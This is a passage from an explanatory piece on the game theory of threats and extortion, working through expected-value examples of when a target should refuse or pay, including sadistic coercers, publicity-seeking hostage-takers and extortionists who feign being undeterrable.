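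If the coercer loses a lot by carrying out its threat, the target can comply more often. Suppose the coercer's attempts to punish a refusal succeed 80 per cent of the time, and it loses 10 each time it succeeds. It then loses an average of 8 per refusal, and the target can comply up to about 48 per cent of the time without making the threat profitable.

These calculations require the target to know what the coercer gains and spends. If it knows nothing about this, Samin advises refusing outright. The coercer also has to know the target's policy or learn it from experience. The target, in turn, has to follow the policy even when the random draw comes up "refuse". A family that has just drawn "don't pay" will want to draw again, and a kidnapper who expects this will still make the threat. One commenter asked how anybody could announce such a policy without being accused of "gambling with lives".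 This would be especially difficult for a government.

### Coercers who enjoy the harm

Both approaches assume that the coercer loses by making a threat if the target refuses, but a sadist may not lose. Suppose he spends 20 on each threat, asks for 50, and spares people who pay so that later targets will believe him. He manages to harm 80 per cent of those who refuse.

If each harm is worth 10 to him, a refusal brings him 8 on average, which doesn't cover the 20 he spent. Refusing can still deter him, but the threat now becomes profitable if the target pays more than about 29 per cent of the time, down from 40 per cent.

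If each harm is worth 30 to him, he gains 24 from each refusal, so he would not be deterred even if nobody ever paid. The same is true of a hostage-taker who wants publicity. In the example based on Lapan and Sandler's model, if holding hostages without winning concessions is worth 10 to the group rather than −5, an attempt has an expected value of 2 even if the government is certain to refuse.

If refusing can't prevent threats, the question is still whether paying makes the target safer, and the two decision theories can agree on the answer. If the sadist would harm people who paid as readily as people who refused, the target should still refuse. If his reputation or an escrow arrangement reliably restrains him after payment, the target should pay, because it loses 50 instead of an expected 80, unless the money would let him threaten many more people.

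But if targets make an exception for sadists, an ordinary extortionist gains by pretending to be one. He could spend 20 on a threat, collect 50 and keep 30. Samin answers that an agent should still refuse anyone who has made himself impossible to deter in order to get paid. To follow this advice, the target must distinguish such an extortionist from someone who simply likes hurting people. A record of attacks on people who had nothing to give is some evidence of real sadism, since an ordinary extortionist would lose money on each attack. The evidence is weaker if an extortionist would expect enough later victims to make the pretence worthwhile.
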